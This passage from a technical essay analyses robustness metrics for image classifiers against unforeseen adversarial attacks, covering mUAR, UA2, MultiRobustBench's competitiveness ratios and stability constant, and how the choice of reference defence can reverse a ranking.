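| ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Both scores rose up to ε = 4. From there to ε = 16, UAR on L∞ gained another 17 points while mUAR lost about 5. At ε = 32, mUAR was almost back to its level at ε = 1, with accuracy on unmodified images 15 points lower. A researcher who tested only L∞ attacks would have chosen the model trained at ε = 16 and missed its weaker resistance to other attacks. The paper attributes this to the models fitting L∞ changes too closely.

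L2 training did better, with an mUAR of 50.7 at ε = 2,400. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computing power and reached only 50.9. Models trained directly on an attack type did much better against that type, with the best UAR for each type above 80 and often above 90.

### Does attack difficulty bias mUAR?

Dai and colleagues accept that UAR corrects for difficulty within one attack type. They object that mUAR weights every type equally, so the difficulty of each type can still bias it, whereas CR also adjusts for difficulty across types.

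The published numbers give this objection little support. Each UAR in the average is already relative to what specialised training achieves on that type, and CR-ind-avg, as used on the leaderboard, also gives every type the same weight. Pooling all 36 tests into a single ratio of sums would instead weight the types by their ATA. JPEG would then count for 14.9% of the score and Fog for 18.8%, instead of 16.7% each. The AugMix model's score would rise from 23.2 to 23.9, and an ordinary ResNet-50's from 13.2 to 13.6. The change is small because the matched strengths left the types with fairly similar ATA totals.

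CR-ind-avg weights accuracy by attack difficulty more strongly than mUAR does. One percentage point of accuracy against any JPEG attack adds about 1.3 times as much to mUAR as one point against any Fog attack. If CR-ind-avg used the same 36 tests and ATA values, a point against the strongest JPEG attack, where the ATA is 1.1%, would add 78 times as much to it as a point against the weakest Fog attack.

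Dividing by ATA cannot remove all of the effect that an attack's difficulty has on mUAR. ATA measures how hard an attack is for a model trained against it, and the attack can be much harder for a model without that training. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 24.9 on Elastic and only 1.8 on JPEG, although specialised training works nearly as well on JPEG as on Elastic. The eight models that Kang and colleagues tested without adversarial training scored between 22.6 and 38.8 on Elastic, but all scored 1.8 or 1.9 on JPEG, so the JPEG scores barely distinguish them. A UAR of 25 is therefore a sign of real progress on JPEG but is ordinary on Elastic. CR has the same limitation because it also compares a defence only with the best result, not with an undefended model.

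### UA2: a plain average

In 2023 Kang and colleagues, with Maximilian Kaufmann as the new first author, rebuilt the benchmark and replaced mUAR with UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy). UA2 drops the normalisation. It is the mean robust accuracy over eight attack types, with one strength for each:

UA2 = (1/8) × Σ Acc(A, ε_A, M)

The eight attack types are JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor from the old score, plus Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel. Wood overlays patterns, Glitch shifts colour bands, Kaleidoscope adds coloured shapes and Pixel makes the picture blocky. The main score uses a medium strength for each type, and separate versions use low and high strengths.

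The revised paper does not explain why it dropped ATA. One likely reason is that it defines unforeseen robustness as expected accuracy over a range of possible attacks, which a plain average estimates directly. Another is the amount of computation ATA needs, since it requires adversarial training at many strengths for every attack type. The original study used 100 classes because that training took so much computation, while the new benchmark covers all 1,000 classes and includes nineteen attack types.

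Without a reference, a UA2 score doesn't show how much improvement is possible. The highest score was 27.7, from a version of DINOv2, a large image model pretrained without labels. That score would be close to the limit if specialised training could reach only 30% on these attacks, but far below it if such training could reach 80%. Kang and colleagues offer human performance as a rough guide instead. People labelled 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of the originals, although they had an easier multiple-choice task.

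The score of 27.7 may also be too high. Under an L∞ attack with ε = 4/255, the same model kept 15.3% accuracy against projected gradient descent and 0% against AutoAttack. All eight attacks in UA2 use projected gradient descent, so stronger searches might lower the score. The earlier finding about training held up under the new score. A ResNet-50 trained on L2 attacks reached 13.9, compared with 10.0 for the best one trained on L∞ attacks and 1.6 for an undefended one.

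### The older baseline in ImageNet-C

Dividing by another model's results was already established in work on accidental damage to images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and frost, at five levels of severity. For each kind c, they add up a classifier's error rates over the five levels and divide by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an early neural network:

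CE(c) = 100 × Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean over the 15 kinds is called mCE. Like mUAR, it takes a ratio of sums for each kind and then a plain mean, and Dan Hendrycks worked on both benchmarks. But mCE uses errors, so lower is better, and its baseline is AlexNet, a weak model, rather than the best available. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, so its errors are on average about 77% of AlexNet's. This figure doesn't show how low the errors could go.

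Hendrycks and Dietterich say that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, in which case mCE is the average error. UA2 is related to mUAR in the same way, because the mUAR formula gives the average accuracy when there is one strength per attack type and every ATA is set to 100%. The choice of baseline still affects the average, since it determines how much each kind of corruption counts.

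ImageNet-C also tests a different kind of robustness, because nobody optimises its corruptions to fool a particular model. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, training a ResNet-50 on L2 attacks raised its UA2 from 1.6 to 13.9 but worsened its mCE from 76.7 to 89.0.

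## How the choice of reference defence changes the ranking

Every competitiveness ratio divides a defence's accuracy by a reference accuracy, which is an estimate of the best attainable accuracy. Two leaderboards could measure identical accuracies for the same defences on the same attacks and still rank the defences differently because they use different reference accuracies.

### How MultiRobustBench estimates the best accuracy

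For each attack, Dai and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on that attack and used their mean robust accuracy as acc*. If they did this for all 180 attacks, they trained 540 networks, plus three on unmodified images. They trained each network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version with the highest robust accuracy on the test set.

The reference defence always uses ResNet-18 because it takes little compute to train. Keeping the network fixed also means that a defence can score higher by using a better network design. If the reference always used the same design as the defence being scored, a better design would raise both accuracies and their ratio might not change.

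Choosing the version on the test set makes the estimate slightly too high, because the chosen version may have won partly by happening to suit those images. The usual practice is to choose on separate validation images, as *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) does. Some selection is useful because robustness can vanish during training. In one of Pan's runs, trained with a single-step attack, accuracy against a 10-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The bias from using the test set is probably small. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points. The luckiest of 100 independent versions with the same true accuracy would gain about 1.25 points, and the gain should be smaller for successive versions from one run, which are far from independent.

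Other choices make the estimate too low. Dai and colleagues average three runs, although acc* is defined as the best result. They also train at the attack strength they test, whereas Kang and colleagues' ATA takes the best result over several training strengths. The largest error probably comes from using a small network without extra training data.

A reference below 10% on CIFAR-10 is too low, because a classifier that always gives the same label reaches 10%. Suppose the reference for one attack is 1% when it should be 10%, and a defence has 5% accuracy there. Its ratio is then 5 instead of 0.5, which adds about 2.5 points to its CR-ind-avg, even though that is an average over 181 tests. A defence with zero accuracy on that attack gains nothing. By comparison, the top two defences on the average-performance leaderboard were 2.3 points apart (67.76 and 65.44).

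### Scores above 100 and an ageing reference

Published results for L∞ attacks with ε = 8/255 show roughly how far a ResNet-18 falls short. Pan reached 50.45% against AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 in November 2026, the best result for a fast training method. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 50.09% and 49.40% for two older methods on PreActResNet-18, a close variant. About 50% is a fair guess for a reference of this kind.

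Bigger networks and more training data reach much higher accuracy. The copy of the RobustBench ranking in *Initial Query*, on Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer, a different kind of network, and compared it with the previous leader. The last column shows what each model would score on this attack if the reference were 50%.

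| Network | Extra training images | Robust accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (Pan) | None | 50.45% | 101 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 58.50% | 117 |
| WideResNet-70-16, the previous leader | Synthetic | 71.07% | 142 |
| ViT-L/2, the vision transformer | Synthetic | 74.97% | 150 |

A score above 100 can come from a better network or from better training data, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. Wu and colleagues trained one smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. It reached 56.85% against a 40-step attack when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and 73.77% when nine-tenths of the images were synthetic. A developer could therefore get much of the credit that Dai and colleagues intended for better design just by adding data.

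A second reference can separate the two effects. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures how much accuracy robust models lose on unmodified images. It compares each model with one fixed undefended model and with an undefended model of the same or a similar design. The loss was still substantial in the second comparison, so differences in design could not explain all of it. Papers using CR could likewise report a defence's ratio to a specialist with the same network and training data, alongside its ratio to the ResNet-18.

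The same fixed reference also becomes less informative over time. A defence with 45% accuracy has a ratio of 0.9 to a reference of 50%, which suggests little room for improvement, but a ratio of 0.6 to the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues reached. References for different attacks go out of date at different speeds. Wu and colleagues improved on the previous leader by 3.9 points for L∞ attacks but by only 1.1 for L2 attacks with ε = 0.5. Because CR-ind-avg weights each accuracy by 1/acc*, an attack with an outdated, low reference influences the ranking more than it would with a current one.

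### Reversing a ranking without changing a defence

Consider two invented defences. A has 60% accuracy on attack 1 and 20% on attack 2, and B has 40% and 35%. If the references are 70% and 40%, the CR-ind-avg scores are:

- A: 100 × (60/70 + 20/40) / 2 = 67.9
- B: 100 × (40/70 + 35/40) / 2 = 72.3

B leads. Now suppose someone trains a better specialist for attack 2 and raises its reference to 70%:

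- A: 100 × (60/70 + 20/70) / 2 = 57.1
- B: 100 × (40/70 + 35/70) / 2 = 53.6

A now leads, although neither defence has changed. A is 20 points better on attack 1, and B is 15 points better on attack 2. If r₁ and r₂ are the references for attacks 1 and 2, A leads exactly when 20/r₁ > 15/r₂, or r₂ > 0.75 × r₁. With r₁ at 70%, A takes the lead when r₂ passes 52.5%. Raising r₂ from 40% to 52.5% is a relative increase of 31%, less than the 50% increase from an ordinary ResNet-18 to the vision transformer on L∞ attacks.

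Raising both references by the same proportion would lower both scores without changing the order. The choice of references can change the order of A and B only if each is better on a different attack, but such pairs of defences are common in a test with attacks ranging from pixel changes to warping.

The next table adds the other variants of CR, the geometric mean and a third pair of references. Each cell gives A's score followed by B's.

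| Method | References 70% and 40% | References 70% and 70% | References 90% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR-ind-avg | 67.9, 72.3 | 57.1, 53.6 | 58.3, 66.0 |
| CR-ind-worst | 50.0, 57.1 | 28.6, 50.0 | 50.0, 44.4 |
| CR-exp | 72.7, 68.2 | 57.1, 53.6 | 61.5, 57.7 |
| CR-max | 50.0, 87.5 | 28.6, 50.0 | 50.0, 87.5 |
| Geometric mean | 65.5, 70.7 | 49.5, 53.5 | 57.7, 62.4 |

Changing the reference defence changes the ranking only under CR-ind-avg and CR-ind-worst, the two leaderboard variants. There are no reversals under CR-exp and CR-max, but only because their references never affect the order.

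CR-ind-worst can be especially sensitive to the choice of reference because it depends on a single reference for each defence. The top two scores on that leaderboard were 3.30 and 3.04. If the two defences had their worst results on different attacks, and the reference for the leader's worst attack should have been 9% higher (for example, 54.5% instead of 50%), correcting it would reverse their ranking.

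### Would a geometric mean be better?

Computer engineers met the same problem when they compared machines by running times. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) recommended the geometric mean for normalised results. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, disagreed and used one of their own examples against them. Two of its computers, X and Y, run two programs that make up 60% and 40% of the workload:

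| | Computer X | Computer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Time for program 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 |

Dividing every time by X's time on the same program gives Y an arithmetic mean of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1 and X a mean of 1, so X looks faster. Dividing by Y's times instead gives X a mean of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4 and Y a mean of 1, so the ranking reverses and Y looks faster.

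The geometric mean gives the same order either way. For n attacks, the ratio between the scores of defences A and B is:

G(A) / G(B) = [ Π (aᵢ/rᵢ) / Π (bᵢ/rᵢ) ]^(1/n) = [ Π aᵢ/bᵢ ]^(1/n)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two accuracies on attack i, and rᵢ is the reference for that attack, which cancels. In the earlier example, B's geometric mean is 8% higher than A's whichever reference is used.

Smith objects that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". It ranks Y above X, although Y takes 36% longer to complete the actual workload. He advises adding up the results first and normalising afterwards, as CR-exp does. If 1,000 images are split equally between the two attacks, A classifies 400 correctly and B 375, so by this standard the geometric mean is wrong to rank B above A.

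That argument is stronger for computers than for defences, because a computer's owner often knows the workload, while an attacker can choose the mix of attacks. An attacker who always used attack 2 would reduce A to 20% accuracy and B only to 35%. So the geometric mean isn't necessarily the right measure just because it gives the same ranking under every reference, but a count of correct answers over an arbitrary mix of attacks isn't necessarily right either.

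The more serious problem in practice is that a single zero accuracy makes a defence's whole score zero. Adding a small constant to every accuracy avoids this, but the choice of constant can change which defence ranks higher. Suppose defence U has accuracies of 60% and 0%, and defence V has 20% and 1%. Adding 1 percentage point puts U ahead by 7.8 to 6.5, while adding 0.1 puts V ahead by 4.7 to 2.5.

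The geometric mean is also too sensitive to small changes when accuracies are just above zero. With two attacks, going from one correct image in 10,000 to ten on one of them multiplies the geometric mean by 3.2. If a test includes many attacks that defeat almost every defence, the geometric mean doesn't depend on the reference defence, but it depends on a handful of images instead.

### Performance profiles

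A performance profile avoids averaging the ratios. Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, introduced it to compare solvers, programs that find the best solution to a mathematical problem. They objected that a few very difficult problems can dominate an average time, while simply counting wins loses the size of each win. For each problem p and solver s, they divide the solver's time by the best time of any solver in the comparison:

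r(p, s) = t(p, s) / (lowest time of any solver on p)

The profile is a curve showing, for each factor τ, the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ:

ρₛ(τ) = (number of problems with r(p, s) ≤ τ) / (number of problems)

At τ = 1, the height of the curve is the share of problems on which the solver is fastest. For very large τ, it is the share that the solver can solve. A failure counts as a ratio larger than that of any solved problem, so it lowers the curve but doesn't cancel the other results, whereas a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero.

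In Dolan and Moré's main example, the best solver depends on what the user needs, which a single average would hide. They tested four solvers on optimal control and parameter estimation problems. LOQO was fastest on about 61% of them. MINOS was the best choice for solving 75% of the problems as efficiently as possible. SNOPT was fastest less often than either, but it solved over 90% of the problems within about 40 times the best solver's time.

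A similar curve for a defence would show the share of attacks on which it reaches at least 50%, 80% or any other fraction of the reference accuracy. With references of 70% and 40%, B reaches 55% of the reference on both attacks and A reaches it on only one. With both references at 70%, each defence reaches 55% on one attack, and only A reaches 80% on either. The profiles therefore depend on the references, but a mistake in one reference has a limited effect. Dolan and Moré proved that changing the results on one of n problems moves a curve by at most 1/n at any point. For 180 attacks, this limit is 0.6 percentage points, whereas one reference that is far too low can change CR-ind-avg by several points.

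Profiles remain among the most widely used tools for comparing solvers, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026). Their main weakness comes from taking the reference from the competitors themselves. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, showed that removing the best solver can reorder the others. Their invented example has five problems and three solvers, with lower numbers better:

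| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Solver 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Solver 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Solver 1 is best on four of the five problems. Solver 3 comes within a factor of 2 of the best time on three problems and solver 2 on only two, so solver 3 looks like the runner-up. Without solver 1, solver 2 has the best time on problems 2, 4 and 5, and is now within a factor of 2 of the best on all five problems, while solver 3 is still within that factor on only three.

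Gould and Scott first noticed the effect in real data, from 207 least-squares problems. The solver ma97 was fastest on 59% of the problems and diag on 34%. The solver mi35 was fastest on the fewest, and its performance profile was the lowest for factors up to 5 times the fastest solver's time. When they removed ma97 from the comparison, mi35 overtook diag and stayed ahead up to a factor of 10. They suggest drawing a series of profiles and removing the leading solver each time until only two are left. This gives a more trustworthy order, but it requires a new comparison for every place in the ranking.

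### How easily do rankings change?

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks vote on the models. They start with benchmarks that use only the order of the models on each task. For these, they adapt Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting systems. With at least three tasks and three models, no such benchmark can satisfy all of the following conditions:

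- No single task always determines the result.
- A model that does better on every task ranks higher.
- The order of two models does not depend on which other models take part.
- The benchmark can handle every possible pattern of results.

The third condition is the one that fails when a benchmark ranks models by how often they beat the others. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models are compared pairwise on each of nine tasks. Models 1 and 2 each have 10 wins in total, and model 3 has 7. Adding a fourth model doesn't change the order of the first three on any task. Model 1 beats the fourth model on six tasks, model 2 on all nine and model 3 on two, which raises their totals to 16, 19 and 9. (The paper gives model 1 a total of 17, but the order is the same.) Model 2 now ranks above model 1 only because it beat the fourth model on more tasks.

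CR uses accuracies rather than ranks, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. With fixed references, a new entry cannot change the order of two defences under CR, because that order depends only on their own accuracies. If the reference is the best accuracy in a growing pool, a new entry can change the order. In the earlier example, adding a defence with 70% accuracy on attack 2 would put A ahead of B, even if the new defence did so badly on attack 1 that nobody would use it. A developer could even submit such a defence to change the ranking.

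For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt measure how much the ranking can change when they replace some of a task's labels with random ones. If a share α of the labels stays intact, a model's expected score becomes α × (old score) plus a constant shared by all models. This preserves the order of the models on that task but reduces the task's weight in the overall average. Changing the reference accuracy for one attack affects CR-ind-avg in a similar way, because it multiplies every defence's accuracy on that attack by the same factor.

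Zhang and Hardt searched for the label changes that would disturb each benchmark's ranking most. These changes could reverse the order of 54% of all pairs of models in OpenLLM, a collection of language-model tests whose tasks often ranked models differently. They could reverse only 11% in GLUE and 12% in SuperGLUE, whose tasks ranked models much more similarly. Across ten benchmarks, including artificial ones for comparison, the correlation between disagreement among tasks and this instability was 0.96.

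These are worst cases, some of which left only about 1% of a task's labels intact. Errors in real reference accuracies would rarely be so large or so well placed to change the ranking. Zhang and Hardt did not test MultiRobustBench. But its attack types are deliberately varied, and no defence is in the top three of both its leaderboards, so its rankings may well be more fragile than those of a benchmark with nine similar attacks.

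### A fixed reference or an updated pool?

A fixed reference makes results easier to compare over time. A score of 65 from 2023 has the same meaning in 2026, and nobody has to recalculate old scores when a new defence arrives. Its drawbacks are that scores can exceed 100 and that the gap between the reference and the best known result grows. Maintaining the reference also takes some work because MultiRobustBench accepts new attacks. One new attack type at 20 strengths would require another 60 reference networks under the original procedure.

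Using the best accuracy among all submitted defences as the reference would keep every score at or below 100 and require no extra training. The reference would also rise as defences improve, but only for attacks that people try to resist. None of the 16 defences originally on the leaderboard trained on Elastic attacks, and Dai and colleagues found that the best of them reached a single-CR of only 38.48 on that type. A pool of only these defences would set the reference for Elastic attacks far below what direct training can achieve, and would give near-perfect scores to defences with a serious weakness. Any pool therefore needs defences trained specifically on each attack. Scionis and colleagues' Defense Optimality Index uses a fixed pool, which at least prevents new entries from changing old results.

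A reasonable compromise is to set the reference for each attack to the higher of the specialist's accuracy and the best submitted accuracy, freeze these values for a year or two, and give each set a version number. Old scores would remain valid within their version, and a new version would show which rankings depended on the outdated references. Publishing the raw accuracies would let anyone check this sooner. MultiRobustBench already plots each defence's accuracy against the specialist's for each attack, so readers can see whether a high ratio reflects a strong defence or a weak reference.

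The choice of reference defence affects the stability constant as well as CR. MultiRobustBench also uses the errors of its ResNet-18 specialists to measure each attack's strength, and the stability constant divides by differences between those errors. If the errors for two attacks are nearly equal, mismeasuring one by half a point can change the result severalfold.

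## The stability constant: how much accuracy changes between attacks of similar strength

The stability constant (SC) is the steepest change in a defence's accuracy between an attack known to the defender and another attack of nearly equal strength. A low value should mean that the defence weakens gradually when an attacker goes slightly beyond what the defender prepared for. The published values are hard to interpret this way, because most of them seem to depend on attack strengths that differ by only one or two test images in 10,000.

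### Attack strength and local stability

Accuracy against an L2 attack with ε = 0.51 should be close to accuracy against one with ε = 0.50. To turn this expectation into a metric, Dai and colleagues define an attack strength function, s, which gives each attack a number for its difficulty. Within one attack type, s can simply be ε. Since ε is not comparable across types, for several types they suggest the lowest error that any available model can achieve on the attack:

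s(P) = min over h of err(h, P)

The leaderboard uses the error of its ResNet-18 specialists to estimate an attack's strength. If they classify 70% of the attacked images correctly, the attack has a strength of 30 points.

The reference model has to be different from the defence under test. If the defence's own error measured strength, every accuracy gap would equal the strength gap and every ratio would be 1. An undefended network would also be a poor reference, because many attacks of very different difficulty reduce its accuracy to almost zero.

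A model h is (L, α)-locally stable if the following holds for every attack P₁ in the knowledge set and every other test attack P₂ whose strength is within α of P₁'s:

|acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| ≤ L × |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

The limit α determines which attacks count as similar, and L is the fastest change in accuracy allowed between them. SC is the smallest L that works, which is the largest ratio over all eligible pairs:

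SC = max of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

Mathematicians call this kind of quantity a local Lipschitz constant. An SC of 1 would mean that the defence's accuracy never changes faster between similar attacks than the specialists' error does.

### A worked example

Suppose a model trained on L2 attacks gives these invented results. The knowledge set also includes unmodified images, which count as an attack of size zero.

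| Attack | Known to the defender? | Strength (reference error, in points) | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 6.0 | 88% |
| L2 | Yes | 30.0 | 68% |
| L1 | No | 8.5 | 84% |
| ReColor | No | 28.0 | 62% |
| StAdv | No | 30.5 | 8% |
| LPIPS | No | 45.0 | 20% |

With α at 3 points, three pairs are eligible:

- Unmodified images and L1: 4 / 2.5 = 1.6
- L2 and ReColor: 6 / 2 = 3
- L2 and StAdv: 60 / 0.5 = 120

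SC is therefore 120. ReColor and StAdv are also within 3 points of each other, but the defender knows neither, so that pair doesn't count. The LPIPS attack is too far from both known attacks to affect the score.

Suppose StAdv's reference error is remeasured as 30.05 instead of 30.5. Dividing the same 60-point accuracy gap by 0.05 then gives an SC of 1,200, even though the model is unchanged and the reference error has moved by only 0.45 points.

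### Why the limit is 3 points

Dai and colleagues set α at 3% because of one defence, manifold regularisation, which trains on clean images with penalties that make the network react less to random changes. It uses no attacks in training, so its knowledge set contains only unmodified images, and SC can compare those only with attacks that are almost harmless to a specialist. At α = 1%, there were too few such attacks to compare, so the defence's SC was 0, the same value that perfect stability would give. At α = 3%, its SC is 1.75.

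Reducing α to 1% changed no other defence's SC. Every other defence on the leaderboard has an SC above 450. Because two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, a ratio that high requires a pair of attacks whose strengths differ by less than 0.22 points. Any α above 0.22 points therefore leaves these scores unchanged.

### The published constants

The table lists the other 15 defences on the original leaderboard, grouped by the attacks they trained on.

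| Training attack | Training method | SC |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | TRADES, with a million synthetic images | 457.71 |
| L2 | Variation regularisation | 904.71 |
| L2 | TRADES | 940.29 |
| L2 | Standard adversarial training | 1,110.00 |
| L∞ | Variation regularisation | 1,801.00 |
| L∞ | Adversarial training with synthetic images | 2,056.50 |
| L∞ | TRADES | 2,164.00 |
| L∞ | Standard adversarial training | 2,309.50 |
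| LPIPS | Variation regularisation | 4,947.00 |
| LPIPS | Standard perceptual adversarial training | 5,823.00 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | Random choice of attack, with learned noise | 1,494.00 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | Worst of the three at each step of the search | 1,803.00 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | Random choice of attack, with learned noise and extra data | 1,901.25 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | Highest loss of the three | 2,145.00 |
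| L1, L2 and L∞ | Average loss of the three | 2,502.00 |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Perceptual adversarial training uses LPIPS attacks.

Variation regularisation is the only method here designed to reduce the loss of robustness on unforeseen attacks. Its SC was 18% lower than that of standard adversarial training when both trained on L2 attacks, and 22% lower when both trained on L∞ attacks. With LPIPS training, its SC was 15% lower than that of standard perceptual adversarial training. The L2 model with synthetic images had an even lower SC, but it also used a larger network.

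### How variation regularisation works

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, proposed the method for a defender who trains on one set of permitted changes, S, and then faces a larger set, T, that contains all of S. Let h(x) be the network's outputs for image x, meaning the scores it gives each class. The variation over T is the largest distance between the outputs for any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images:

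V(h, T) = average of [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Variation limits the extra loss from facing T instead of S:

1. For one image, take the version in S with the highest loss and the version in T with the highest loss. Both belong to T, because T contains S.
2. If the loss changes by at most ρ for each unit of change in the outputs, the two losses differ by at most ρ times the distance between the two outputs.
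3. That distance can't exceed the largest distance between any two versions in T. Averaging over images gives loss(T) − loss(S) ≤ ρ × V(h, T).

The defender doesn't know T and so can't compute V(h, T). Training therefore reduces the variation over S:

min over h of the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(h(x′), y) + λ × max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

The first term is ordinary adversarial training, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty can help with unforeseen attacks only if low variation over S leads to low variation over T. Dai and colleagues proved such a relationship for a class of linear networks and norm-limited attacks. For ResNet-18 they only measured it, in 315 saved networks for each of two training attacks. In all of them, variation over T stayed below a linear function of variation over S. They caution that their bounds can be loose and may predict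 the actual loss poorly.

The gains in accuracy were nevertheless large. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against an attacker who could use either the training attack or StAdv on each image:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the training attack | Accuracy when the attacker can also use StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% |
| L2 with the penalty | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% |
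| L∞ | 82.83% | 47.47% | 4.38% |
| L∞ with the penalty | 72.91% | 48.84% | 18.62% |

The L∞ model lost almost 10 points of clean accuracy in exchange.

In their 2025 work on continual training, Dai and colleagues tested the method again with a larger network and a weaker penalty. The method raised an L2-trained model's accuracy against StAdv from 0.79% to 13.41% and its union accuracy over 12 attack types from 0.10% to 5.40%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Much of this benefit is possible without searching for the worst pair of images. Penalizing how far random noise moves the outputs gave a union accuracy of 6.23%, although accuracy on the L2 attack itself fell from 70.02% to 66.66%.

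### Equal strength does not make attacks alike

The theory behind variation regularisation limits the size of the gap in loss, which corresponds to the numerator of SC. It doesn't divide by a difference in strength. The 2025 paper extended the bound to any two attacks, including pairs where neither contains the other:

loss₁ − loss₂ ≤ M × average of (how far attack 1 can move the outputs + how far attack 2 can move them) + D

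M measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the outputs, and D accounts for the error from estimating on a limited sample of images. For losses between 0 and 1, D is about 0.014 with 10,000 images and 95% confidence. The right-hand side doesn't shrink to zero as the attacks' strengths converge, because two attacks of equal strength can both change the outputs a lot.

SC requires more than this, because with a constant L the accuracy gap must shrink to zero as the strength gap does. That is reasonable within one attack type, since an L2 attack with ε = 0.501 permits almost the same changes as one with ε = 0.500. But an L2 attack and a StAdv attack permit different changes no matter how close their reference errors are. In the worked example, the model's accuracy is 68% against one and 8% against the other, and using a StAdv attack with a reference error of exactly 30 points would hardly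 change that gap.

If two attacks have exactly equal strength but the accuracies differ, no finite L satisfies the definition. Adding more attacks to a benchmark tends to produce pairs that are closer in strength, which raises SC for any defence that is better against some attack types than others. Such a defence would then score worse because it was tested more thoroughly.

### Strength gaps of one or two images

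If accuracy and strength are on the same scale, a constant L implies a strength gap of at most 100/L points. For the highest published value, 5,823, the gap is at most 0.017 points, or fewer than two of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's test set.

The digits of the published constants allow a closer estimate. Dai and colleagues don't report which pairs of attacks produced them, so what follows is an inference from their table:

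1. The defence's accuracy gap is a whole number of images, n, out of 10,000.
2. An attack's strength is the average error of three reference networks, so the strength gap is a whole number, m, out of 30,000.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives SC = 3n/m.

Multiplied by 7, the four L2 constants become 3,204, 6,333, 6,582 and 7,770, allowing for rounding. All four are whole numbers divisible by 3, as the formula predicts for m = 7. A random number with two decimals would fit this pattern only about 2% of the time. The choice of 7 came after seeing the data, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but the other groups also fit small values of m:

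| Training attack | m | Strength gap | Accuracy gaps, from lowest SC to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 7 | 2⅓ images | 10.7, 21.1, 21.9 and 25.9 points |
| L∞ | 6 | 2 images | 36.0, 41.1, 43.3 and 46.2 points |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 4 | 1⅓ images | 19.9, 24.0, 25.4, 28.6 and 33.4 points |
| LPIPS | 3 at most | 1 image at most | 49.5 and 58.2 points at most |

For LPIPS, if m were above 3, the accuracy gap would be larger than the 71.58% accuracy that the model with the higher SC achieves on unmodified images. For the other groups, multiples of m are possible but less likely. For example, m = 14 would require all four L2 accuracy gaps to be even numbers of images.

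The calculation assumes that the leaderboard measures accuracy and strength on the same scale, as the paper's definitions do. If the leaderboard's code had divided accuracy changes in percentage points by strength gaps expressed as fractions, the sevenths in the L2 constants could only have come from a strength gap of at least 2.3 points. Setting α to 1% would then have changed the scores, but it did not.

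The simplest explanation for the shared denominator is that one pair of attacks determined all four L2 constants. The models' ranking would then depend only on how much each model's accuracy differed between those two attacks. Variation regularisation would rank above plain TRADES because its gap was 83 images smaller. The pair would have determined the scores because two sets of reference networks happened to have almost the same error, not because anyone chose it for its importance.

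Differences this small are well within the noise. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points, about 21 times the L2 strength gap of 0.023 points. Some of this error cancels when two attacks use the same images, but not all of it, because each attack has its own separately trained reference networks. If one of those networks had classified one more image correctly, m could have been 6 instead of 7, and the highest L2 constant would have risen from 1,110 to at least 1,295. For LPIPS, lowering m from 3 to 2 would raise the constant of 5,823 to at least 8,734.5.

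### Comparing defences with different training attacks

The MultiRobustBench website advises using SC only to compare defences with the same training attack. The knowledge set determines which pairs are eligible, so two models with identical accuracies can have different constants. If the model in the worked example had trained on ReColor instead of L2, with the same six accuracies, its SC would be 21.6 instead of 120. If it had trained on no attacks, its SC would be 1.6. The same effect probably explains much of manifold regularisation's score of 1.75.

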